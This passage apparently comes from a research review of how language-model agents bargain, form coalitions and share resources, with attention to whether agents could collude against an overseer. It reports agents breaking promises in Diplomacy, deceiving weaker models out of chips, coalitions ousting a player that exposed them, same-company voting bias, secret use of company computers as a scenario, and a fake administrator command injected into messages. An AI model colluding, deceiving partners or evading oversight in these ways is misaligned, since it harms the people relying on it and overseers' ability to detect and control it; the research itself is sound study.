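A steady preference should also survive changes that don't alter the game itself. Bin Tareaf tested changes of format, which only presented the same information differently, for example by putting the persona in a table. He also tested changes of content, which altered what the agents were told, for example by describing the persona as self-interested or instructing them to reason step by step. Across the games in which he could run a statistical test, changes of content shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes of format did so in 8 of 71.

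Sensitivity to content is often reasonable, since an agent told it is self-interested should behave differently. Format effects are rarer but harder to justify. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40. In the ultimatum game, the mean offers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B differed between formats by almost half of the sum being split, although each altered format had only two runs of 50 games. Several other models' offers did not change.

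Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, an instruction many researchers would consider harmless, lowered its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. Two experimenters could therefore test the same model with the same payoffs and reach opposite conclusions about whether it tends to cooperate.

Bin Tareaf also looked for signs that the models were replaying experiments from their training data. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma he changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known pattern in human experiments, but here it only lowered the model's score. The models' answers about whether they recognised a game did not predict how they played.

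The naming game shows how easily such a test can mislead. Six models agreed on a name as early as the rules could register an agreement. Full records survived for five of them, and in those the agents had matched on the first name in the list from the first interaction. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, but Bin Tareaf first took the match to mean that the agents were retrieving an answer and not negotiating. When he gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models still settled on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. The agents evidently shared a preference for that name, but also had to do some negotiating without a common order.

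In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none matched them in the last. People normally contribute less as the game goes on. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible.

He graded his findings on three levels: exploratory, robust and transferable to people. Only the result that agents form shared names was graded robust. The rest, including all the bargaining results, are exploratory. The plan he published before the runs began included the margins for matching human behaviour but not the grading scheme.

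The main limit is the choice of models. All were small enough to run on one graphics card, and the Qwen3 models ran with their optional reasoning mode off. R1-Distill, the only reasoning-trained model, is distilled from a larger system and completed only part of the tests. Its result is a good reason to repeat the 40-point test on stronger reasoning models, but one model is not enough evidence that reasoning training was the cause. The human benchmarks also come mostly from Western university participants, and offers and refusals differ across cultures.

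The language agents bargain in also affects what they offer and how often they accept. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) paired four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) so that each always faced a different one. They kept the instructions in English but added a line telling the agents to bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi. Average opening offers were 43.3 out of 100 in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. Responders accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The Hindi acceptance rate, 88.3%, was not significantly lower than the English one.

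The lower Punjabi offers persisted when Sinha and colleagues reworded the added line and when they wrote it in Punjabi script, which makes an accident of phrasing less likely. But in a game where the agents haggled over a price, the language made no significant difference to who got the better deal. The agents' final payoffs in the ultimatum game also changed little, so the effect is real but modest. The researchers also did not let the models reason at length before answering, which may have made them rely more on surface cues.

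Ultimatum game results for the leading models of 2026 seem scarce. The closest evidence concerns gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that the order of the options strongly affected whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would answer. On one task, about autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. It refused so often overall that the researchers left it out of their analysis. Two other recent Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, never refused. This evidence is indirect, because it involves refusals rather than inconsistent choices, and gambles rather than dividing a sum, but it suggests that sensitivity to order is not confined to small models.

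### Ten rounds with the same partner

Most of these experiments are single encounters. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) had 300 pairs of agents play ten rounds in their simulation system, Light Society. Each agent's persona was based on real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and living conditions. In a one-round version, the mean offer was 41.0 out of 100, very close to the human benchmark, and agents refused low offers far more often than high ones.

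Over ten rounds, the mean offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. The refusal rate rose through the middle of the game, peaked at 19.0% in round 7, and dropped to around 2% by the end. Guan and colleagues say this resembles what people do in repeated ultimatum games.

The final round is hard to explain by a fixed dislike of unfairness. At an offer of 27, a responder with α = 0.8 would be 46 points behind and should refuse, yet almost none did. The responders may have lowered their standards as they got used to poor offers. Or they may never have minded the inequality much and refused in the middle rounds to get better offers later. If they knew the game was about to end, refusing could no longer get them better offers. In that case, their preferences could have been stable while their tactics changed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by scripting the proposer to make the same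 low offer early in some games and late in others, and by concealing the number of rounds.

Either way, the first round alone would have given the wrong impression of these agents, because proposers asked for about 60 points in that round and 73 by the tenth.

### Changing an agent's sense of fairness

A developer might try to set agents' preferences, most simply by giving them a persona. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game. It gave away 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous", and 22.1% when they changed that one word to "selfish".

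Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the model for what differed between the generous and selfish prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which researchers can interpret. They combined the features that differed most between the two prompts into a single direction of change. Then they gave the model the neutral prompt again and pushed its activity along that direction while it answered. Pushing one way moved its gifts towards an even split, and pushing the other way moved them towards zero.

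The same push also raised or lowered Llama-3.1-8B's offers in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer it would accept, and it changed how much the model entrusted to a partner in an investment game. It had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles that also had numerical answers. These results count against the most extreme sceptical reading, that a model memorises a separate answer for each famous game. Llama-3.1-8B seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms for fairness in several games, even if it learned them from human texts.

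Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, focused on the responder and used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The model normally accepted offers of about 30 or more out of 100, and an altruistic persona lowered that threshold to about 10. They also put six worked examples with reasoning into the prompt, and could move the threshold between roughly 10 and 40 by varying how many showed a player accepting. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would accept. By pushing the activity along the direction the classifier had learned, they could set thresholds between 30 and 60, and an agent with a threshold of 60 refuses even an equal split.

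These two experiments differ on what makes a responder altruistic. Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruism, because it leaves the proposer with more. But when Zhang and colleagues pushed their model in the generous direction, it became more demanding as a responder. A developer who wants to make bargaining agents "more altruistic" would have to decide whether the agents should give in to greedy partners or resist them.

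Agents also follow instructions to be greedy or selfless only partly. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games in which two agents had up to five rounds to divide $10. They tested six models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and prompted each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy and selfless agents almost always picked strategies that suited their roles, but the shares they proposed or accepted were less extreme than the researchers expected. For example, the researchers expected greedy proposers to open by demanding at least 70%.

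Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback keeps models from fully acting out extreme characters. But some of the shortfall may arise because the expected shares can conflict. They expected a greedy responder to end with at least 60%, but a responder who accepts an offer from a greedy proposer keeping 70% gets only 30%. Opening demands are better evidence, since a proposer chooses them before its partner acts. A correction in October 2026 reversed one of the original conclusions. The first analysis had included combinations of role and strategy that never occurred. After the researchers removed them, agents that stuck to their assigned roles came closer to the expected human behaviour in nearly every case.

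Even a carefully measured preference may not carry over to another game. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used personas to give agents 24 sets of priorities. They measured the agents' preferences with 15 standard tests, then had them play three social dilemmas. The test results did not consistently predict how the agents played.

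Predictions from one dilemma to another worked better. To make them, Abels and colleagues estimated how much an agent cared about its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how it made decisions, including how far ahead it planned and how often it repeated its last action. Separating preferences from decision-making matters because an agent may overfish out of greed or because it didn't think about next month. Models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others, so the agents' behaviour was not arbitrary. But a questionnaire or a one-off division game may be a poor way to discover what guides it.

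### What a mean offer can reveal

Agents' average offer can be close to the human average even when the agents don't behave like humans. The twelve mean offers in Bin Tareaf's experiment average 42.5%, close to the human 40%, but only one of the models was near 40%. The same can happen within a single model. If it offers 50% in two games out of three and 20% in the third, its mean is also 40%.

An average ultimatum offer also reflects both generosity and caution about being refused. One way to separate them is to compare ultimatum offers with gifts in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. People offer 40% on average in the ultimatum game and give 28% in the dictator game. Llama-3.1-8B offered 47% in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game and gave 46.4% in Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, so the threat of refusal seems to have made little difference to it. The comparison is loose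 because the two experiments used different prompts. If it holds, the model may value equality for its own sake, but the results fit equally well with an agent that says "half" whenever someone asks it to divide something.

The mean offer is still useful to someone dealing with an agent, because it shows what a partner typically gets under that prompt and in that language. It can also reveal a difference between two conditions, if the researcher repeats the comparison with other wordings. To predict whether the agent would desert its partners for a better deal, a researcher needs to know its threshold and see that threshold move when the alternative improves. So far, one small reasoning model has clearly passed that test. The evidence favours the sceptical reading for the other small models and leaves the question open for the much stronger ones that companies now deploy.

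## Bargaining and coalitions among three or more agents

In the ultimatum game, a responder who dislikes an offer can only refuse it. With a third agent, two can often make a deal that excludes the third. A group that wants to collude therefore has to find a division that enough members will accept, and keep to it when one of them gets a better offer. If the collusion fails, someone may have refused to share, or the agents may not have worked out which division enough of them would accept. An overseer should not rely on agents making the second kind of mistake, since better models will probably make it less often.

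### A compromise that never came to a vote

In Ali's first game, which had fallbacks of 41, 42 and 42 points, three copies of one model had to agree on a plan. The second group's representative publicly asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the first group's representative offered a different plan.

| Plan | First group (makes the offer) | Second group | Third group | Groups that gain |
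|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered by the first group | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The second representative voted no, and all three groups got their fallbacks. The proposer ended with 41 points when it could have had 51 or 57.

Greed alone does not explain this, because a greedy proposer that expected the veto would have offered the plan that gave it 57 points. If the second representative accepts a loss with probability q, offering the 77-point plan yields 77q + 41(1 − q) points on average, which is more than 57 only if q is above 16/36, or about 44%. In Ali's main experiment, representatives facing a loss voted no all 83 times.

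That experiment consisted of 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In every game, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. Two copies of the proposer then received the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three votes. One copy also received a count of how many groups would gain under each plan. With these counts, 31 of the 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone, compared with 6 without them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5).

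The proposer could have worked out the counts from the payoffs. The counts also did not make sharing more rewarding, so many of the failures without them were probably failures of reasoning. But the model may not have learned from the counts how to predict votes. As Ali points out, it could succeed just by choosing any plan marked with a three. Of the 31 successful offers, 17 were the plan that the other representative had requested and 14 were the compromise that gave the proposer a higher payoff. A selfish proposer that had worked out the votes would have chosen the compromise every time.

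The improvement also brought Qwen only to about the level of random choice. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have offered a mutual gain half the time. With the counts, Qwen did so 52% of the time. Without them it did so only 10% of the time, apparently because it was drawn to the largest number in its own column, which belonged to a plan that could not pass. A proposer that simply put the other side's request to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games.

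The voters made no such mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and rejected every offer that would have left their own group with fewer points, but the software showed each voter its payoff under the offer beside its fallback. Ali had also tested the model beforehand on simple choices of this kind and had dropped a smaller model that made two errors in 24. The proposer therefore seems to have trouble taking the other groups' payoffs into account. The agents mostly didn't do this well, even though they were copies of one model and each could have asked how it would vote in the other's place.

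### Majority rule and the group that loses

In an earlier study, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game offered eight plans, only one of which benefited everyone. Ali ran each game under majority rule and under unanimity, both with and without the other representatives' messages, for a total of 24 final offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and one group lost points in each of those deals. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

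The veto protected the weakest group mainly by preventing any deal, since 22 of the 24 votes under the unanimity rule ended in the fallback. The proposers shared responsibility for this with the other two representatives, because none of the 24 counteroffers those two made under the rule was the compromise. In six further games where the groups' interests aligned, every vote passed the plan that was best for all, so the model could reach agreement when no group had to give anything up.

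To find out what the proposers were missing, Ali gave GPT-4.1 the recorded negotiations and asked it for new final offers. Some prompts included a count of the groups that would gain and an instruction to assume that voters support a gain and oppose a loss. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, this help raised the number of compromise offers from one to nine. Ali did not put the new offers to a vote, but the result suggests that GPT-4.1, like Qwen, could compromise once someone else had worked out how the others would vote.

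Majority rule can also make it hard for the losing group to break up the majority. In the game with 100 points and an empty core, the agent left out could always offer one of the others a better split. The second group in Ali's first game could not do this even under majority rule, because both other groups did best under the plan that took nine points from it, and nobody could change the plans. Three agents who can divide a prize however they like may therefore have more trouble keeping a coalition together than three agents who must choose from a few fixed options, such as schedules for a shared machine.

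Ali's experiments cover one model at a time, with known payoffs and one final offer. The representatives were told to compete, so the votes also do not show whether a model would leave a partner out without such instructions.

### Earlier bargaining tests and what counts as a failure

Research on bargaining between language models began largely with two-player games. In NegotiationArena (Bianchi et al., 2024), pairs of agents trade resources, haggle and divide money. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) summarises the NegotiationArena results as showing little variety in the models' strategies.

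Also in 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues published a test with more parties and several issues to negotiate. It is based on scoreable games, a classroom exercise in which each party has its own scores for the possible outcomes. According to Albayaydh and Zhao, GPT-4-level models negotiated reasonably well without special training and coped with variations on the game. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated the experiments with more models and added measures of negotiation quality. Citing this replication, Albayaydh and Zhao warn that the choice of model and set-up can change the results, which makes negotiation studies hard to compare.

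*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had people and language models play the same bargaining game, and cautions that similar total gains can hide important differences in how the players behaved. Ali's first game shows the same problem on a small scale. The second representative asked for a deal that suited everyone, but the final payoffs would have been identical if it had refused everything.

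When Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents to agree on a fair allocation, only 4.2% of attempts succeeded, whereas two agents who bargained under a fixed procedure always reached a deal. However, they say that the three-party task did not produce usable results, so the low success rate may be poor evidence that a third agent makes cooperation harder. An early analysis of their two-party tests had also made free-form bargaining look much less successful than it was, because the software failed to recognise some of the agreements. After they corrected this, one model's success rate was about 97%.

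### Teams whose members say they would stay

Agents can also choose their partners without bargaining over shares. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, from April 2026, treats this as a hedonic game, in which each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own team. An arrangement of teams is Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to move to another existing team or form a team of one while the other agents stay where they are.

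Nash stability considers only one agent leaving at a time, so an arrangement can be Nash stable even if two agents would both gain by leaving together. The core rules out such arrangements. Nash stability is stricter than the core in another respect, because one agent's wish to join a team makes the arrangement unstable even if the team would not want the agent.

To decide what a team is worth, the researchers scored each agent from 0 to 1 in mathematics, facts and logic. They took the best score in the team for each skill, averaged the three and subtracted a cost of coordination. All members then share the result equally. If M is the average of the best scores and k is the number of members, each member gets

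(M − 0.15k^1.3) / k.

An example from the study shows that such a rule can prevent any stable arrangement. Suppose there is only one skill, at which a strong agent scores 1 and a weak agent 0.4. Working alone, the strong agent gets 0.85 and the weak one 0.25, but as a pair they get about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one gains by leaving, so neither arrangement lasts.

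Each of the 2,400 episodes began with six agents arranged in teams. One agent could change teams in each round, and the episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers compared several ways of asking the agents for their preferences. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, makes an agent list what each team's members can do, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate the team's performance and consider the cost of coordination before it chooses.

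| How the agents formed teams | Share of episodes that ended stable |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| Direct question about preferences | 41.8% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% |

Under the last method, stability was higher with only GPT-4 agents (78.5%) or only Claude agents (81.2%) than in the mixed group, but lower with only Llama agents (62.3%). The mixed group gave more accurate answers than any of the three single-model groups. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten.

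These percentages do not show that the agents found teams that served their interests. With the scores in the study, each of the six agents would get more alone than with its best possible partner. The first GPT-4 agent, for example, would get about 0.57 alone. Joining its best partner, one of the Claude agents, would raise M from 0.72 to 0.75 but would also raise the coordination cost from 0.15 to 0.37, leaving each agent with about 0.19. Under the study's formula, the only stable arrangement is six teams of one, yet the average team had about two members.

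The discrepancy is possible because the researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. The agents had to estimate coordination costs themselves, so they may have judged partners to be more useful than they were under the formula. Their calculations were also unreliable. In one reasoning sample printed in the study, an agent estimates that its two-member team is worth 0.42 but puts each member's share at 0.14, when half would be 0.21.

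The new prompt clearly made agents more consistent. They gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers asked them directly. Consistency helps a team stay together, but an agent that said "stay" regardless of its payoff would also be perfectly consistent. The formula also fixes equal shares in advance, so the agents had no division to dispute. The study is therefore better evidence about how to organise a cooperative team than about whether colluding agents could divide their gains.

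### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Players have much stronger reasons to break alliances in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then write their orders simultaneously. They need allies to advance, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

AI systems have played Diplomacy well since 2022, when Meta introduced Diplodocus for a version without messages and Cicero for the full game. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert players describe how Diplodocus could propose an alliance through its moves alone. Playing Germany, traditionally an army power, it built up a navy early, which committed it heavily to one partner. This was more convincing than a friendly message because the navy would be much less useful if Germany changed sides. One expert still avoids the full opening because it feels "uncomfortably committal".

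Both systems had special training for the game. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that describes the board in text so that ordinary language models can play without such training. They tracked the promises four models made while each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 broke 51.2%.

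| Promises broken | To stay neutral | Not to attack, or to defend | To join an attack | To support another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that demand little of them and break those that would limit their freedom most. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern, because a player can usually stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must name the right units and places in the game's notation. The researchers count a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and the researchers found that support orders, which models rarely used, were often invalid.

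The neutrality column is therefore the best evidence of deliberate betrayal, because a player normally has to act to break a promise of neutrality. By that measure, Kimi K2 still broke almost three times as many promises as Gemini. Its higher overall rate was not mainly a result of promising more joint attacks, since it would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made each kind as often as Gemini did. The judging adds some uncertainty. In a check of 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o at different temperatures agreed on 84%, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

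The percentages also cover only the orders that immediately followed a promise, so an alliance that lasted ten turns and then collapsed would count as many kept promises and perhaps one broken one. Other results bear on when alliances break down. Models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies at first and rivals later. As a model gained territory, it increasingly rated the other powers as enemies. This is roughly what the conflict reading predicts when power shifts, since a stronger player gains less from its old bargains. But the other players also have reason to turn on whoever is winning, so the leader's suspicion may have been justified.

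Claude Opus 4 was the exception to this souring of relations. The developer of AI Diplomacy, writing for the online publication Every, likewise reports that Claude often preferred peace to victory, whereas OpenAI's o3 schemed against the other models. Still, o3 kept unusually good relations for such a strong player. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when Duffy and colleagues removed the negotiations, but by only 0.65 points with negotiations, a lead that could have been chance. This result fits the researchers' earlier suspicion that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but it would fit equally well if Kimi K2 gained more from negotiating.

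Instructions strongly affected how aggressively the models played. Mistral Small initially ordered 58.9% of its units to stay where they were, but only 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the prompt to emphasize that players could win only by attacking. A model's peaceful play in one version of the game is therefore weak evidence of a peaceful disposition.

Alliances in the game were also vulnerable to tricks. In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of negotiations to win over six hostile opponents, all played by Mistral Small. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command inserted in the message worked 31% of the time. Appeals to reason and fairness achieved little. An agent might be able to break up a coalition of weak models without offering them anything, though Duffy and colleagues tested only one target model.

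### Voting out an ally

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) built a game, inspired by the television show *Survivor*, in which players must eventually abandon most of their partners. Seven agents, each running on a different model and identified only by a random name, play five rounds. In each round, every agent chooses another for a private talk, makes a public speech, and votes secretly to remove a player. The five removed players then choose the winner from the last two.

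A sample game that Murphy prints shows how the alliances can develop. The players' names are strings of letters, shortened here to their initials.

| Round | Players left | Removed | What happened to the alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | W | X and Z promise not to vote against each other, and so do Q and F |
| 2 | 6 | H | X and P vote against Q, who survives |
| 3 | 5 | Q | X, P and Z vote against Q, while F keeps its promise to Q |
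| 4 | 4 | F | X and P vote against F |
| 5 | 3 | Z | X and P vote against Z, X's partner since the first round |

Q and F never voted against each other, and both lost. X kept its promise to Z for four rounds, during which Z's vote was useful to X, and broke the promise when only three players were left and any two could remove the third. In its final speech, X presented the betrayal as proof that it put principles above loyalty. P won the game. According to Q, P had also agreed in round 3 not to vote against Q, then voted against Q in the same round.

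Q's removal in that round is more relevant to an overseer. P said openly that it and X had agreed to be suspicious of any player who dwelt on who had made deals with whom. Q pointed out that P and X were using almost the same words and argued that they were secretly coordinating. X, P and Z then removed Q and gave its talk of alliances as a reason. The agreed rule thus helped the coalition get rid of the player that was exposing it. Everyone in this game expects scheming, and one sample cannot show how often agents do this, but the pattern is worth looking for in longer records.

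Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. Removed players can no longer win, so they lose nothing by voting for either finalist. In games whose two finalists came from different companies, removed players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if its model came from the same company as their own (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic's models it was 3.7 points, which could be chance.

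The voters did not know which models they were judging. They may have found a speech more persuasive when it resembled what they would have written themselves. Even so, the effect could help related models collude, since they would not have to identify each other first. But it is a small bias in a vote with nothing at stake, and gives little reason to think that an agent would accept a loss to help a related model. Murphy notes that the models received no explicit reward for winning and might behave differently if the stakes were higher.

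The *Elimination Game Benchmark* uses a similar mixture of private alliances, votes and a final jury. Both games force every alliance to end, because only one player can win, so the rules would partly explain a high rate of betrayal. Agents that had obtained 100 hours of machine time could all keep some of it, and would have less reason to betray each other.

### So Long Sucker and the problem of keeping track

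The mathematicians and economists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed an even harsher game, So Long Sucker, in 1950. Four players start with chips of different colours, and the last player remaining wins. Having more chips does not reliably help, and a player can win with none (*So Long Sucker*, 2024). Players need help from others to survive, but to win they must also outlast any partner that helped them reach the end.

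There is still little evidence on how language models play this game. In an informal test in January 2026, four models played 162 games. Gemini 3 Flash often persuaded weaker models to hand over their chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank", and then kept them. When all four players were copies of Gemini, they did not use the bank. They took turns under a rotation scheme, and each won about a quarter of the games.

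The copies' restraint might reflect loyalty, as the collusion reading suggests, or the trick might work only on players who cannot see through it, and four equally capable copies would be hard to fool. One person who tried a public version of the game found that an AI opponent kept losing track of who held which chips, and even claimed that this person had eliminated players when everyone was still in the game. An agent may therefore hand over its chips because it has misread the board, rather than because it has decided to trust another player.

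A better test would put two copies of Gemini in a game with two other models of similar strength and have the software restate the position before every move. If the copies spared each other even when betrayal would win the game, it would be much stronger evidence of loyalty than four copies taking turns. If they exploited the weakest player even when it was a copy, the four copies probably took turns only because that was the best deal available among equals.

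## Shared resources: do agents restrain themselves and keep to rules?

The four copies of Gemini that took turns winning So Long Sucker each gave up some games to win others later. Users of a shared stock face a similar trade-off every month, because what they take now cannot regrow. Colluding agents may face it too. If three agents secretly use a company's computers and one uses so much that the overseer notices, all three lose access.

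### The largest catch that lasts

Piatti and colleagues gave the name GovSim to the simulation that contains their lake game, in which five agents fish each month and the remaining stock then doubles. If S is the stock before fishing and H is the total catch, the next month starts with 2(S − H) tons, or with 100 if that is less. The stock does not shrink as long as

2(S − H) ≥ S, which means H ≤ S/2.

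The largest sustainable monthly catch is therefore half the fish in the lake, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. Agents that keep to this limit each catch 120 tons in a year, compared with 20 tons if they empty the lake in the first month.

One agent can still gain by taking more. If John takes 30 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each, the lake starts the next month with 60. To refill it in a single month, the group must leave 50 tons, so the five agents can catch only 2 tons each. Over the two months, John catches 32 tons and each of the others catches 12. Each would have caught 20 if everyone had taken 10 tons a month, so John gains 12 tons and the other four lose 32 between them. He comes out ahead only because the others also cut their catch to refill the lake. If all five take 10 tons again in the second month, only 10 tons remain.

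In 2024, most models failed this test. Only the largest ever preserved the stock, and even the best lasted the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did much better when the agents could talk to each other. A greedy newcomer made the catches less equal and in some cases ended the cooperation.

The agents seem to have overfished partly because they struggled with the arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt warning that the fish stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated amount. They called this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiments with three runs per set-up and confirmed the pattern, in which large models such as GPT-4-turbo could preserve the stock with or without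 the sentence, while smaller models failed without it.

The sentence helped, but it contains both a moral hint and the answer to the arithmetic, so it is unclear from this result which of the two the small models lacked. Ali's bargaining agents improved in much the same way when the prompt gave the number of winners under each plan, without any moral hint. The arithmetic is therefore the more likely explanation, though nobody seems to have tested the two parts of the sentence separately.

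Curvo and colleagues also put DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same groups, and report that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave as it did. That influence would help agents sharing a fishery to limit their catch, but it could also help a price-fixing cartel, where one capable agent might teach the others to keep to the agreed price.

How the prompt describes the other agents also matters. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told the fishermen how much they liked, trusted or listened to each other. They tested these three kinds of relation on four models, and in groups of three fishermen, friendly groups clearly looked after the lake better than hostile ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But friendly prompts were not reliably better than prompts that didn't mention relations. They helped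 Llama-3.3-70B in several set-ups, made little difference to GPT-4.1 in groups of five, and sometimes made the other two models do worse. Much of the gap between friendly and hostile groups may therefore come from the harm done by hostile prompts.

### A fisherman who can take everything

All five fishermen in GovSim have the same rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to $120 again. There are twelve rounds, and the agents know how many remain. Borah ran four versions:

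- In the equal game, all four choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- In the boss game, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took.
- In the king game, the last agent can take everything that is left.
- In the lying king game, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand, and the others see only the announcement.

An agent earns a third of a point for each dollar it takes, and each of the four agents earns a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 points for its catch and 15 for the $60 that remains, and the pool refills. Over twelve such rounds, the king earns 240 points. If it seizes the whole $75 instead, it earns 25 points, but only once. Even a completely selfish king should therefore wait until the last round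 to seize the pool, when doing so earns it only 5 points more than taking $15.

Most models did not wait. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs in each cell.

| Model | Equal game | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
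| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In examples of runs where the pool survived, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round, then took a large share. A patient, selfish player would behave in roughly the same way, so the pool's survival is not evidence of good character. Of five other models Borah tested, only Gemini 3.1 Flash matched GPT-4o's record in the ordinary king game.

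Most models that could identify the best strategy for a selfish king did not follow it when they played one. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of 96% of what the peasants had left, and the pool lasted one round. Yet in a separate test of 50 questions, GPT-4o-mini always chose a catch that the pool could sustain. When Borah asked six models whether immediate seizure or a sustainable strategy would yield more over several rounds, each answered correctly at least 92% of the time.

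Borah also reports that the more of the pool the leader took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.93 across six models). Part of that relationship is built into the game, because a pool that the king has emptied cannot last. In the boss game, three of the models that always preserved the pool as equals often or always lost it. This is more puzzling, because a boss can take no more than a worker can, and moving last should if anything help it compensate when the others take too much. Either the word "boss" or the position of moving last seems to have changed how the models played.

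### Running down a reserve that could have lasted

A collapse counts as a failure only if the agents could have avoided it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) checked this by calculating what better players could have achieved under the same rules.

In their simulation, four copies of one model run households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and has a surplus of 7.25 from the day. It must therefore find another 2.75, which makes 11 for the whole group. It can draw on the reserve, cut its own use, or fall back on the public grid. The reserve holds 60 kWh. If S is its level, K its capacity and r its rate of renewal, it regains

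rS(1 − S/K)

in each round. That quantity is largest when the reserve is half full, where it equals rK/4.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand fixed and changed only r. In the scarcest version, r is 0.611, so the reserve can regain at most 9.17 kWh per round, 1.83 kWh less than the households want. To close the gap, each household would have to give up just under 0.5 kWh a night, or under 5% of its demand. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own power on throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's supply later. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

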